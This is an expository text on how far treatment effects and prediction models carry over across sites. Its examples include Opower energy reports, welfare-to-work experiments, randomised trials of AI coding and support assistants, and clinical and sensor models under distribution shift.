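The WIN programmes differed in content as well as location. Dehejia and colleagues avoided this problem by using a "treatment" that is the same everywhere. Many parents want at least one child of each sex, so couples whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. In most countries, chance decides the sex of the children, so this works like an experiment. They used census records to repeat it in 166 samples, each from one country in one year, covering 61 countries since 1960. They also estimated the effect on whether the mother had a job.

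Having two children of the same sex raised the chance of a third by about 4 percentage points on average, but the effect ranged from slightly negative to 15 points, according to a summary by the IGC, an economic research centre. Sampling noise could not explain this spread. The effect tended to be larger in richer countries and in countries with more educated women, and was close to zero in much of sub-Saharan Africa.

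Dehejia and colleagues then used each sample to forecast the effect in every other sample, which gave about 28,000 pairs. When the two samples were similar in education, income and so on, the error was close to zero on average. When they were one standard deviation apart on one of these measures, the error was typically 5 to 10 percentage points, larger than the average effect. Geographical distance had no clear relation to the error.

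To find out which information helps most, they used different sets of variables to forecast each sample from all the others. Individual characteristics, such as the mother's age and both parents' education, made the forecasts of third births somewhat better. Site-level variables, such as national income and women's participation in the labour force, removed nearly all the error. For the effect on mothers' employment, only the site-level variables improved the forecasts.

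This matters because most methods for carrying effects over focus on individual characteristics. Dehejia and colleagues point out that even these can mean different things in different places, since a 35-year-old woman in a poor country may respond differently from one in a rich country. But their test was easier than the problem a planner faces. Each country appears nearly three times on average, so the data used to forecast one sample often included the same country in another year.

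They also needed a lot of data. In a separate exercise, they forecast each sample from the earlier one their model picked as the best match. The errors ranged from −5 to 8 percentage points until about 1985, when 54 samples were available, and stayed between −3 and 2 after that. Few programmes have anywhere near 54 trials. More data did not help without a model of the differences, because pooling all earlier samples left an error that never shrank to zero.

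### When the early sites are unrepresentative

Forecasts from past sites can be systematically wrong if the sites that run trials are unusual. Allcott calls this *site-selection bias*. It can arise when a site's chance of adopting or evaluating a programme is correlated with the programme's effect there.

He tested for it by imagining a forecaster who had results from only the first ten Opower trials. The forecaster would have been in a strong position, with data on 508,000 households across the country and a treatment that hardly varied. The reports cut electricity use by about 1.7 percent at these ten sites, but by an average of 1.26 percent at the next 101.

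Adjusting for household characteristics did not close the gap. Reweighting the first ten sites to resemble the later ones left the forecast at about 1.7 percent. A regression model raised it to 1.9 percent, because more homes at the later sites had electric heating, which is associated with larger savings. The forecasts for individual sites were not positively correlated with the actual effects. For a national programme, the error would have overstated the first year's savings by \$560 million to \$920 million.

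Allcott found several reasons why the early sites did so well:

- Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more.
- Many utilities began with customers who used a lot of electricity and had more to save, then expanded to others.
- Utilities owned by investors mostly joined later, and the reports had smaller effects on their customers, perhaps because these customers trusted them less.

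It makes sense to start where a programme will do the most good, but this means that ten successful replications can all overstate the effect at other sites. The trial that first showed the idea could work covered about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb and found effects three to six times larger than those at the first ten Opower sites.

Medicine has similar problems. In the 1990s, two large trials found that carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a hardened artery in the neck, was relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. But the trials had accepted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates. Death rates were significantly higher at other hospitals, where drugs might have been better for some patients.

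Trials from other sites can be a better guide than local evidence that lacks a control group. Allcott also estimated the effect at each of the first ten sites without using its control group, for instance by comparing electricity use before and after the reports began. On average, these estimates were further from the true effect than forecasts from trials at other sites.

### Who is at a site and what the site is like

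Effects can vary because sites have different people (composition) or because the sites themselves differ (context). Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) separate the two in *Is it who you are or where you are?* by estimating how much effects would still vary if every site had the same mix of people.

In the earlier example, a course that adds 10 points for young people and 2 for old people had an average effect of 7.6 points in one town and 4.4 in another, where fewer people were young. If we reweight both towns so that half of their people are young, both effects become 6 points, so the difference came entirely from the towns' age mix. But if the course adds only 5 points for young people in the second town, the reweighted effects are 6 and 3.5 points, and age mix doesn't explain the remaining gap.

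Lu and colleagues did this for 59 sites in three American welfare-to-work experiments, with 69,399 participants in total:

1. They took all the participants together as the common target.
2. At each site, they weighted people so that the site resembled this target on 23 characteristics, including past earnings, education and number of children.
3. They estimated the standard deviation of the true site effects before and after weighting, with sampling noise removed both times.

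Effects on employment two years later had a standard deviation across sites of 6.0 percentage points before weighting and 5.7 afterwards, so the measured characteristics explained just under 10 percent of the variance ($1-(5.7/6.0)^2$). Lu and colleagues conclude that other factors, such as features of the sites, mainly explain the variation.

That may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests, because weighting made the samples much less informative. The median site had 729 people before weighting and the equivalent of 181 afterwards. The 95 percent interval for the weighted standard deviation therefore runs from 3.6 to 8.3 points. At the lower end, the characteristics would explain more than half of the variance. At the upper end, effects would vary more after weighting than before. Some of the remaining variation may also come from personal characteristics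 that nobody measured. If young people in the second town gain less because fewer of them have a computer at home, the gap in the example is still due to composition, even though it looks like context.

Differences in who took part also affected how the experiments compared. Before weighting, Florida's Project Independence looked like the least effective of the three. After weighting gave all three the same mix of people, it no longer did, although its new estimate was very uncertain. It may have looked least effective at first because its participants were harder to help.

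Galiani and Quistorff compared subgroup effects in the three slum-upgrading experiments, which gave families in El Salvador, Uruguay and Mexico almost identical houses. The houses raised an index of satisfaction by about 1.0 in El Salvador and 0.3 in the other two countries, a statistically significant difference. But housing had been much worse in El Salvador before the experiment. When they let the effect vary with characteristics such as education, income and earlier housing quality, they could not reject the hypothesis that people with the same characteristics gained equally in all three countries (p = 0.24).

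They take this as evidence that the result generalises. The evidence is fairly weak, because the test checked 34 coefficients at once with only 905 households and could easily have missed a real difference. When they instead reweighted the countries to resemble one another, the effect carried over in only one of three comparisons. They argue that reweighting produces false alarms when populations differ this much.

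### Does anything generalise?

Vivalt's study of development programmes seems to suggest that little carries over from one site to another. She collected 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme, from school meals to microfinance. In the median case, a prediction based on other studies of the same programme and outcome would get the sign of a study's result right 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Only 9 percent of the variation between studies was sampling noise.

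These figures are less discouraging than they look. If we know $\mu$ and $\omega$, the chance that the effect at a new site has the same sign as the average is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\mu|}{\omega}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A chance of 67 percent means that the average effect is only 0.44 standard deviations from zero. This can happen because effects vary widely, but also because the average is close to zero. If a programme does almost nothing anywhere, its sign at the next site is a coin toss, yet the forecast "almost nothing" would be accurate. In Vivalt's data, predictions got the sign right 98 percent of the time for outcomes with large average effects and little variation, and 53 percent of the time for those with small average effects and a lot of variation.

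The share of variation that is real can also mislead because it depends on the size of the studies. When samples are large enough, there is almost no noise, so nearly all the variation is real even if there is very little of it. Conditional cash transfers, for example, pay families on conditions such as sending their children to school. Across 36 studies of their effect on school enrolment, 96 percent of the variation was real, yet this was one of the few cases where predictions would get the sign right at least 90 percent of the time. Vivalt argues for judging generalisability by the true variance between studies, $\omega^2$, which does not depend on sample size.

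The other effects that passed 90 percent were those of bed nets on malaria and text-message reminders on attendance. The link between treatment and outcome is short in all three cases, which probably matters. A net keeps mosquitoes out in any country, and a payment for going to school rewards the outcome that researchers measure. Microfinance and financial literacy training, which depend on what people do with the money or knowledge, scored only slightly above 50 percent for most outcomes.

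Vivalt's 67 percent also ignores everything a planner might know about the programme. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, for example, which is a warning to any government that plans to copy a charity's success. The published version, Vivalt (2020), reports that taking study characteristics into account reduces the variation appreciably. The economist Rachel Glennerster thinks generalisability is much less of a problem than Vivalt does and is not convinced by her way of measuring it, according to *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*

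The direction of an effect has often carried over even when its size did not. All 111 Opower trials showed energy savings, and the new houses made people more satisfied in all three countries. A planner who only needs to know whether a programme does more good than harm can rely on such results more safely than one who needs to know whether it will repay its cost.

For microcredit, how much effects vary across sites also depends on the part of the outcome distribution examined. In *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2019), Rachael Meager applied hierarchical models to seven randomised trials of expanded access to small loans. She estimated that about 60 percent of the variation between the trials was sampling noise, so they disagreed less than they had appeared to. The remaining variation was moderate, and the average effects on household businesses and consumption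 were small and possibly negligible.

*Aggregating Distributional Treatment Effects* (Meager, 2022) estimates the effects of microcredit across the distribution of outcomes such as household profit. Between the 5th and 75th percentiles, the effect was close to zero and precisely estimated. In the upper tail, it was possibly large but very uncertain, especially among households with previous business experience. A few very large profits can shift an average, so it is safer to forecast that microcredit will leave most of the profit distribution unchanged than to forecast its average effect.

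## Whether AI tools help novices more than experts

Opower's energy reports hardly changed from one site to the next, but AI tools for work change every few months, so anyone comparing trials of them has to consider which tool people used as well as who they were. A common claim is that AI assistance helps the least skilled workers most. If that were true everywhere, a firm could decide who should get a new tool without running its own trial.

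### Customer support

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), which followed 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, and the study compared changes in their output with changes among agents who didn't have it. Managers decided who got it first, so the rollout was not randomised, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

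The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. (The figures in the 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues were 14 percent overall and 34 percent for novices.) The gain was 36 percent for the least skilled fifth of agents, judged by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. For the most skilled fifth, output did not change significantly and the quality of service fell slightly. Gains also varied with experience among agents of similar skill. Those in their first month solved 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with over a year's experience solved no more than before.

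The developer gave extra weight to top performers' chats when training the assistant. The assistant probably passed their methods on to weaker agents, so it was of little use to the top performers themselves.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a randomised trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. In early 2024, 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents got an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The assistant raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, but fell by 0.28 points for the highest-rated fifth, whose customers were also slightly more likely to come back.

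Those rating changes look too large to take at face value. The lowest-rated agents used the suggestions in only 39 percent of chats, so the estimates imply that using them in every chat would add 2.1 points. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since agents with unusually bad ratings one month tend to do better the next, and those with unusually good ratings tend to do worse. Comparing treated and control agents within the same fifth removes this problem, but a regression that assumes one time trend for everybody does not. The speed results are less exposed to the problem because Ni and colleagues grouped agents by ratings rather than speed. Access shortened chats by 5.9 percent in the lowest-rated fifth and made no significant difference in the top two fifths.

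### Software development

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials tested the 2022–23 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as people typed. Developers who adopted it completed 26 percent more pull requests (pieces of work submitted for review) per week, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

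Only the Microsoft data include the developers' experience. The estimated gain was 39 percent for developers with less than the median time at the company and 13 percent for the rest. It was 40 percent for junior staff and 7 percent for senior staff. According to the paper's abstract, less experienced developers gained more, but neither gap is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.13). The gaps in the effect of being *offered* Copilot are significant, but newer staff were also more likely to adopt it, so those gaps reflect both the tool's benefit and people's willingness to try it.

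A trial of 96 Google engineers hints that AI tools help experts more than novices. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimate in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that the company's internal AI tools cut the time spent on a complex task by about 21 percent, with a wide margin of error. Engineers who spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied only experts. Their 16 developers had worked on the large open-source projects in the trial for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time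 and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 percent, so surveys are a poor substitute for trials here.

This trial included no novices, so it can't show that they would have done better. But the developers rated how familiar they were with each type of task, and the slowdown seemed larger on the familiar ones, though the sample is too small to be confident about this. If this pattern is real, the same person can be a novice on one task and an expert on the next, so personnel records won't show who is a novice on a given task.

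### Small businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, contradicts the claim that AI tools help novices more than experts. The researchers gave half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the other half ordinary training guides. The assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15 percent better.

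Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, weaker performers more often followed generic suggestions such as cutting prices or advertising more. These can cost money without fixing what is wrong with the business. Stronger performers tended to choose advice that suited their circumstances.

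### Why the results differ

| Setting | AI tool | Who counts as less skilled | Effect on them | Effect on the more skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software support | GPT-3 assistant, 2020–21 | Lowest fifth on speed, resolution and satisfaction | 36% more problems solved per hour | No significant change |
| Alibaba support | Qwen assistant, 2024 | Lowest fifth on customer ratings | Chats 5.9% shorter | No significant change |
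| Microsoft | Copilot, 2022–23 | Below-median time at the company | 39% more pull requests | 13% more |
| Open-source projects | Mainly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | Nobody | – | Tasks took 19% longer |
| Kenyan businesses | GPT-4 assistant | Businesses doing badly before the trial | Nearly 10% worse results | Perhaps over 15% better |

"Novice" means something different in almost every row. A developer who had been at Microsoft for nearly two years counted as short-tenure, but might have programmed for decades elsewhere. A support agent with thirteen months in the job was in the most experienced group. Everyone in the Alibaba trial had worked there for less than a year, so they were all novices by tenure, yet the estimates range from a large gain to a loss. A Kenyan shop can do badly because of its location, even if its owner is skilled.

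The kind of task seems to best explain the Kenyan result. A support agent gets a suggested message for a problem that usually has a known solution, and the customer's reply soon shows whether it worked. A shop owner has to choose among many plausible suggestions and may wait weeks to see the results, so the owner needs judgement that a weak performer may lack. An outdated model can't be the reason, because the Kenyan shop owners used GPT-4, which is newer than the GPT-3 model that helped weak support agents. But the support tool had learned from the company's own best agents, which few tools do. The studies also differ in country, outcome and what the control group received, so we can't tell from a handful of them which difference matters.

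The programming studies also measured different things. Becker and colleagues timed tasks that developers had defined in advance. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, and a developer can split the same work into more of them. Cui and colleagues think the size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company, but if Copilot changed how junior staff split their work more than it did for senior staff, part of the estimated gap would reflect that change rather than a difference in productivity.

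Skill at working with AI is another possible modifier that most of these studies did not measure. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), an experiment in education, treats it as separate from skill at the task and argues that it determines who gains. It reports that training and some conceptual guidance narrowed the differences between users without lowering average performance. If newcomers are good with AI at one firm but not at another, the effect among "novices" will differ between the firms for the same reason that the effect among skilled people differed between Los Angeles and New York in the language example.

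### A treatment that changes between studies

All of these estimates describe older systems. Copilot in 2022 completed lines of code. By late 2025, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task while the developer does something else. Both count as "AI assistance" even though they are different tools, and the old versions disappear. Publication adds to the delay. The journal version of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues came out in 2025, over four years after most of the rollout, and the Alibaba paper of 2026 covers a tool from early 2024.

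Small updates may not matter much. Support agents who got the GPT-3 assistant later, in a more recent version, gained about as much in their first month as the early users had. Larger changes may matter more, and the best evidence on them is a second trial by METR, the research organisation behind the trial with 16 experts. From August 2025, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers, with an interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. For the new developers, it estimates a cut of 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less time to 9 percent more.

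The estimate for roughly the same experts went from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster within a year. If the two estimates were independent, chance alone would produce a change this large about one time in forty. Better tools are the obvious explanation, but the developers also had more practice with AI by then, and the ten who returned may not be typical of the original 16. Whatever the cause, the 2025 result is not good evidence that AI slows experts down today.

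*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such trials. Its advice includes:

- keeping the model version fixed during the trial, and reporting the version, prompts and settings;
- checking whether people in the control group use AI anyway;
- stating whether participants are novices or experts at the task, and whether they are used to AI;
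- treating a single study as evidence about one configuration of people, task and tool, rather than about AI in general.

Fixing the version makes it clear which tool caused the effect, but the tool may be out of date by the time anyone reads the results. The guidelines also call for a p-value below 0.005 before researchers claim a new causal effect. The overall Copilot result, with a p-value of about 0.01, would not meet that standard, and the subgroup gaps among developers who adopted Copilot fall far short of it.

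### When people refuse to work without AI

In September 2022, Microsoft began offering Copilot to developers in a trial. Only 8.5 percent of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks, and the company later sent reminders. By the following April, so many people in the control group wanted the tool that Microsoft ended the trial early.

By late 2025, METR was struggling to find developers who would do half of their tasks without AI for \$50 an hour. The pay cut from \$150 an hour in the first trial probably also made recruitment harder. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others submitted tasks but left them unfinished when random assignment ruled out AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

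Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and that AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, or 25 percent. If the developer withholds from the trial three of the five tasks where AI helps, AI cuts the total in the trial from 14 hours to 12, or 14 percent. Random assignment still gives the right estimate of AI's effect on the tasks in the trial, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work.

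METR thinks its new estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, examines why METR's overall estimate was a speedup of only 6 percent. Under assumptions chosen to favour high speedups, it gets 20 percent. The analyst uses this figure to illustrate what selection could hide, not as a best guess.

Refusal to take part in a trial can also distort comparisons between novices and experts. The trial will understate novices' gains if the novices who depend most on AI decline, and experts' gains if those who decline are experts who run several agents at once. METR's data don't show which is more common.

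The possible remedies have their own drawbacks. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but we would learn less about their normal work. Developers would also hold back fewer tasks if each were assigned to use AI for everything or for nothing, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the estimates would be less precise.

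### The version of the claim that survives

The evidence that AI tools help novices more than experts is strongest for customer support. Two large studies at different companies, using different models, found that the weakest performers gained the most, while the best performers benefited little and lost some quality. The claim is plausible for programmers using the autocomplete tools of 2022–23, but the evidence is weak, and none of these trials tests it properly for coding agents. For open-ended business decisions, the Kenyan trial suggests the opposite.

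A manager deciding who gets a current AI tool should therefore be wary of relying on job tenure. It is probably more useful to ask whether workers can tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and how soon they would find out if they misjudged one. Even in customer support, the results are a reason to let the best agents ignore the tool, and to check the quality of their work as well as their speed.

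## Predictive models in environments they were not trained on

A manager deciding who should get an AI tool needs to know the tool's effect. A hospital that wants to know which patients will recover needs a prediction of the outcome itself. As with the boom that raised everyone's earnings, an effect can carry over when the outcome doesn't, because the outcome also depends on what would happen without the treatment:

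$$E[Y(1)\mid X=x]=E[Y(0)\mid X=x]+\tau(x).$$

A prediction of the outcome therefore needs both parts to stay the same, unless changes in them happen to cancel.

Predictive models also lack the protection of random assignment, because they are trained to use anything that correlates with the outcome. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) gives two examples from image recognition: snowy backgrounds are associated with wolves, and rulers with malignant skin lesions. A model that relies on rulers will fail at a clinic that photographs every mole next to a ruler, even though the disease is the same there.

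However, predictions are easier to check than effects, because a hospital can wait and see who recovers.

### Five schizophrenia trials

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) ran this check on 1,513 patients from five trials of antipsychotic drugs, which had recruited at 194 sites on four continents. They used 217 variables recorded at the start, such as symptom scores, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whether a patient would be in remission four weeks later. Their main method was the elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables.

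The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that the model predicts correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

| How they tested the models | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within a trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| On a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
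| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Cross-validation randomly divides a trial's patients into ten parts, trains a model on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The results were similar with other definitions of recovery and with random forests.

Two thirds of the fall, from 0.72 to 0.60, happened before the models were tested outside the trial they were trained on. That part is due to overfitting, where a model picks up random noise in its training data. Only the fall from 0.60 to 0.54 could be due to a change of environment.

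Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure:

- The patients may have been too different. One trial enrolled teenagers, one older adults and one people in their first episode, and remission rates ranged from 24 to 47 percent. But the models didn't carry over reliably between the most similar trials either.
- The trials may not have collected the right data, or enough of it. They recorded nothing about patients' social circumstances, for example.
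- Outcomes may depend on how a trial recruits and treats its patients. These are site-level variables, so a model trained on one trial can't take them into account. Large companies ran all five trials to similar standards, so ordinary clinics would probably differ more.

### Later evidence on schizophrenia

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* that the original study's models performed poorly because they had too many variables for so few patients. They pooled 18 placebo-controlled trials, including the same five, and drew training and test patients at random from the pool so that differences between trials could not cause a poor result. With 33 variables (30 symptom scores, age, sex and whether the patient got a drug or placebo), the elastic net scored 0.58. When they added 184 variables of simulated noise, it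 scored 0.54, the same as in the original study.

They then combined five kinds of model, using only the 33 variables. The combined model scored 0.60 with 384 training patients, 0.63 with 4,384, and 0.68 on three further trials not used in training. When they held out each of the 18 trials in turn, 16 of the results were within the range expected from holding out random patients instead.

This is good evidence that a change of trial doesn't have to ruin a prediction. It shows that surplus variables could have caused the original failure but, as Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't prove that they did. They also describe their own scores as far from clinically useful. The model may even rely on the trivial fact that patients who start close to the threshold for remission don't have to improve much to cross it.

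Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, tested a harder transfer between two groups. The first had established schizophrenia, an average age of 41 and a remission rate of 31 percent after three months. The second was in a first episode, with an average age of 26 and a remission rate of 68 percent. A model trained on the first group scored 69 percent on that group and 63.5 percent on the second. A model trained on the second group scored 62 percent on that group and 66 percent on the first.

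But the models were much better at predicting how ill patients would be than how much they would improve. When models were trained on one group and tested on the other, the correlation between predicted and actual severity was 0.40 in one direction and 0.58 in the other. For the percentage change in symptoms, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.14. Accuracy also differed by sex, ethnicity and medication.

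Even a model that predicts remission well everywhere might not help a doctor choose a treatment. Among patients with four-week data in the 18 trials, 36 percent of those on antipsychotics were in remission, compared with 31 percent of those on placebo. Many patients who recovered on a drug would probably have recovered without it, so a model of remission mostly predicts $Y(0)$. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, a 2026 review, finds that most studies in its field don't separate features that predict recovery on any drug from features that predict which drug works better.

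One way to separate them is to test the model on untreated patients. *Structural imaging predictors of ketamine response in treatment-resistant depression* did this with a model based on brain scans. Balanced accuracy was 60 percent for ketamine patients in outside groups, but 41 percent, no better than chance, for patients who had received only saline. We would expect this if the model had learned something specific to ketamine, although 60 percent is a modest score.

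### Random splits and held-out sites

Cross-validation usually splits the data at random, so the test data come from the same environment as the training data. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) measures how misleading such tests can be. Its models use a smartphone's magnetic sensor to locate a person walking in an underground mine from small local distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. They are scored on precision, which is the share of predictions for a given stretch of tunnel that are correct, averaged over the stretches.

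A study in a former silver mine trained 112 model configurations and tested each in three ways. Median precision was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 on a phone that had supplied no training data, and 0.532 when both the phone and the person carrying it were new.

The random split did so well partly because the test data were nearly copies of the training data. Each input to the model was a window of up to 700 consecutive phone measurements, taken at 50 per second. If each window starts one measurement after the last, neighbouring windows share 699 of their 700 values, and a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set. Starting windows 100 measurements apart instead of 2 lowered the random-split score by a median of 0.256, although some of that drop came from having less training data.

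A random split can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. Adding the phone's tilt and heading to the full magnetic reading improved the random-split score in both mines studied, but lowered the score when the phone or person was new. Perhaps the way someone holds a phone helps the model identify a particular walk, which doesn't help it with anyone else's walk.

Platte and colleagues returned to the silver mine 34 months later with a newer phone, carried by someone whose data they had kept out of training. The best type of model had a median precision of 0.42 on the stretches that were still accessible, compared with 0.02 by chance. If they had scored it on all the original stretches, its precision would have appeared to fall from 0.66 to 0.19, but half of that fall would have come from counting stretches that nobody could reach any more.

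The remedy is to hold out whatever will be new when the model is in use, such as whole hospitals, devices, people or years. The resulting performance estimate will still be wrong if the held-out sites are unlike the eventual targets, as the first ten Opower sites were.

### Dividing a loss of accuracy between the two kinds of shift

When a model does worse in a target, Cai and colleagues divide the loss between covariate shift and conditional shift, since the two need different repairs. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's error rate in the source $P$ among people with characteristics $x$, and $R_Q(x)$ its error rate among such people in the target $Q$. We can compare these two rates only for kinds of people who occur in both places, so the method uses a "shared" population $S$, made up mostly of people who are common in both. The increase in error is then

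$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P]=\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{covariate shift}}+\underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{conditional shift}}+\underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{covariate shift}}.$$

Suppose a model predicts who has a job. In the source, 80 percent of people are young, and the model is wrong for 10 percent of the young and 30 percent of the old, or 14 percent overall. In the target, only 20 percent are young, and the error rates are 15 and 35 percent, or 31 percent overall. The shared population is half young and half old. Its average error is 20 percent with the source's error rates and 25 percent with the target's. Of the total increase of 17 points, covariate shift accounts for 12 (from 14 to 20 percent and from 25 to 31 percent) and conditional shift for 5 (from 20 to 25 percent).

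When $X$ includes many characteristics, analysts train a second model to predict from $X$ whether a person comes from the source or the target. People the model can't classify confidently get the most weight in the shared population.

The two covariate terms suggest different repairs. The left term is large when the target has more of the people for whom the model already predicted poorly, and reweighting the training data may be enough. In one test, Cai and colleagues trained a model on data with too many people aged 25 or under, and reweighting raised its accuracy in the general population from 69 to 80 percent. The right term is large when the model predicts poorly for people who were rare or absent in the training data. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66 percent accurate in the general population, and new training data from all ages raised this to 73 percent.

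To test conditional shift, the researchers again used West Virginia and Maryland but left education out of the employment model. Accuracy was 70 percent in West Virginia but 61 percent in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed much of the loss to conditional shift. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 percent without any Maryland training data.

The method needs some outcomes from the target environment, so it can diagnose a loss of performance but not predict one. A model can also become much worse for one group without the average showing it. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues) presents a method that searches for such groups and then for the variables responsible.

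### Conditional shift dominates in tables of data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used this decomposition to find out which kind of shift does more damage in practice. They built a benchmark called WhyShift from five large datasets on income, moving house, public health insurance, taxi rides and road accidents. In 169 pairs of source and target, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Conditional shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87 percent of these pairs. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of 80 percent.)

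The likely reason is that a row in a census table leaves out most of what determines a person's income, while a photograph usually contains what someone needs to label it. The income data had only nine features, so richer data might show less conditional shift. The 87 percent figure also covers only cases where a model got much worse.

Liu and colleagues traced one of these losses to a missing feature. A model trained in California to predict whether someone earns over \$50,000 lost about 10 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, mainly among people with degrees in fields such as business and education. They guessed that language mattered in those jobs and added each person's English proficiency, which cut the loss to about 2 points. Adding it made no significant difference in South Dakota. In Puerto Rico, collecting 250 training cases from the affected group also helped more than collecting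 250 at random.

Changing the algorithm helped less. In a comparison of 22 methods, including several designed to withstand shifts, the ranking varied from one target environment to another. Ensembles of decision trees usually did well in the target environment, but they lost about as much accuracy as other methods and may have done well only because they were more accurate to begin with.

### Accuracy on the line

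These results also showed that a pattern known as "accuracy on the line" does not always hold. Researchers working mainly with images had found that a model's accuracy in the target was close to a linear function of its accuracy in the source. Accuracy still fell, but the best model in the source was usually the best in the target, so it seemed that developers could choose a model without target data.

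Liu and colleagues checked this with thousands of model configurations in each of seven settings. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of variation in target accuracy that a straight line explains.

| Source and target | Outcome | Points of accuracy lost | Share due to conditional shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City to Bogotá | Long taxi ride | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| California to Puerto Rico | Income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
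| Mississippi to Hawaii | Moved house | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California to Oregon | Severe accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger to older Californians | Income | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The line fits well in the two settings where covariate shift dominates and poorly in the other five. But there are only seven settings, all hand-picked, and the last is artificial. Among the top five, the line doesn't fit worse in settings with a larger share of conditional shift.

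The relationship can even reverse. Among the 83 configurations in the silver mine that scored above 0.95 on the random split, those that ranked higher there tended to rank lower on a new phone (a rank correlation of −0.56) and with a new person (−0.65). *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) cites another paper whose title reports the same thing: *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. ("ID" and "OOD" mean in and out of the training distribution.)

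### Looking for relationships that stay the same

Some researchers have tried to train models that use only stable relationships. Suppose a hospital predicts the severity of an illness, $Y$, from a patient's exposure to a toxin, $X_1$, and a lab test, $X_2$. Exposure causes the illness, and the illness determines the test result:

$$Y=X_1+e,\qquad X_2=Y+u.$$

The random errors $e$ and $u$ are independent. The variance of $e$ is 1 everywhere, but $u$ has variance $v$, which depends on the laboratory. The relationship between the test and severity therefore varies across hospitals, even though the relationship between exposure and severity is the same at all of them.

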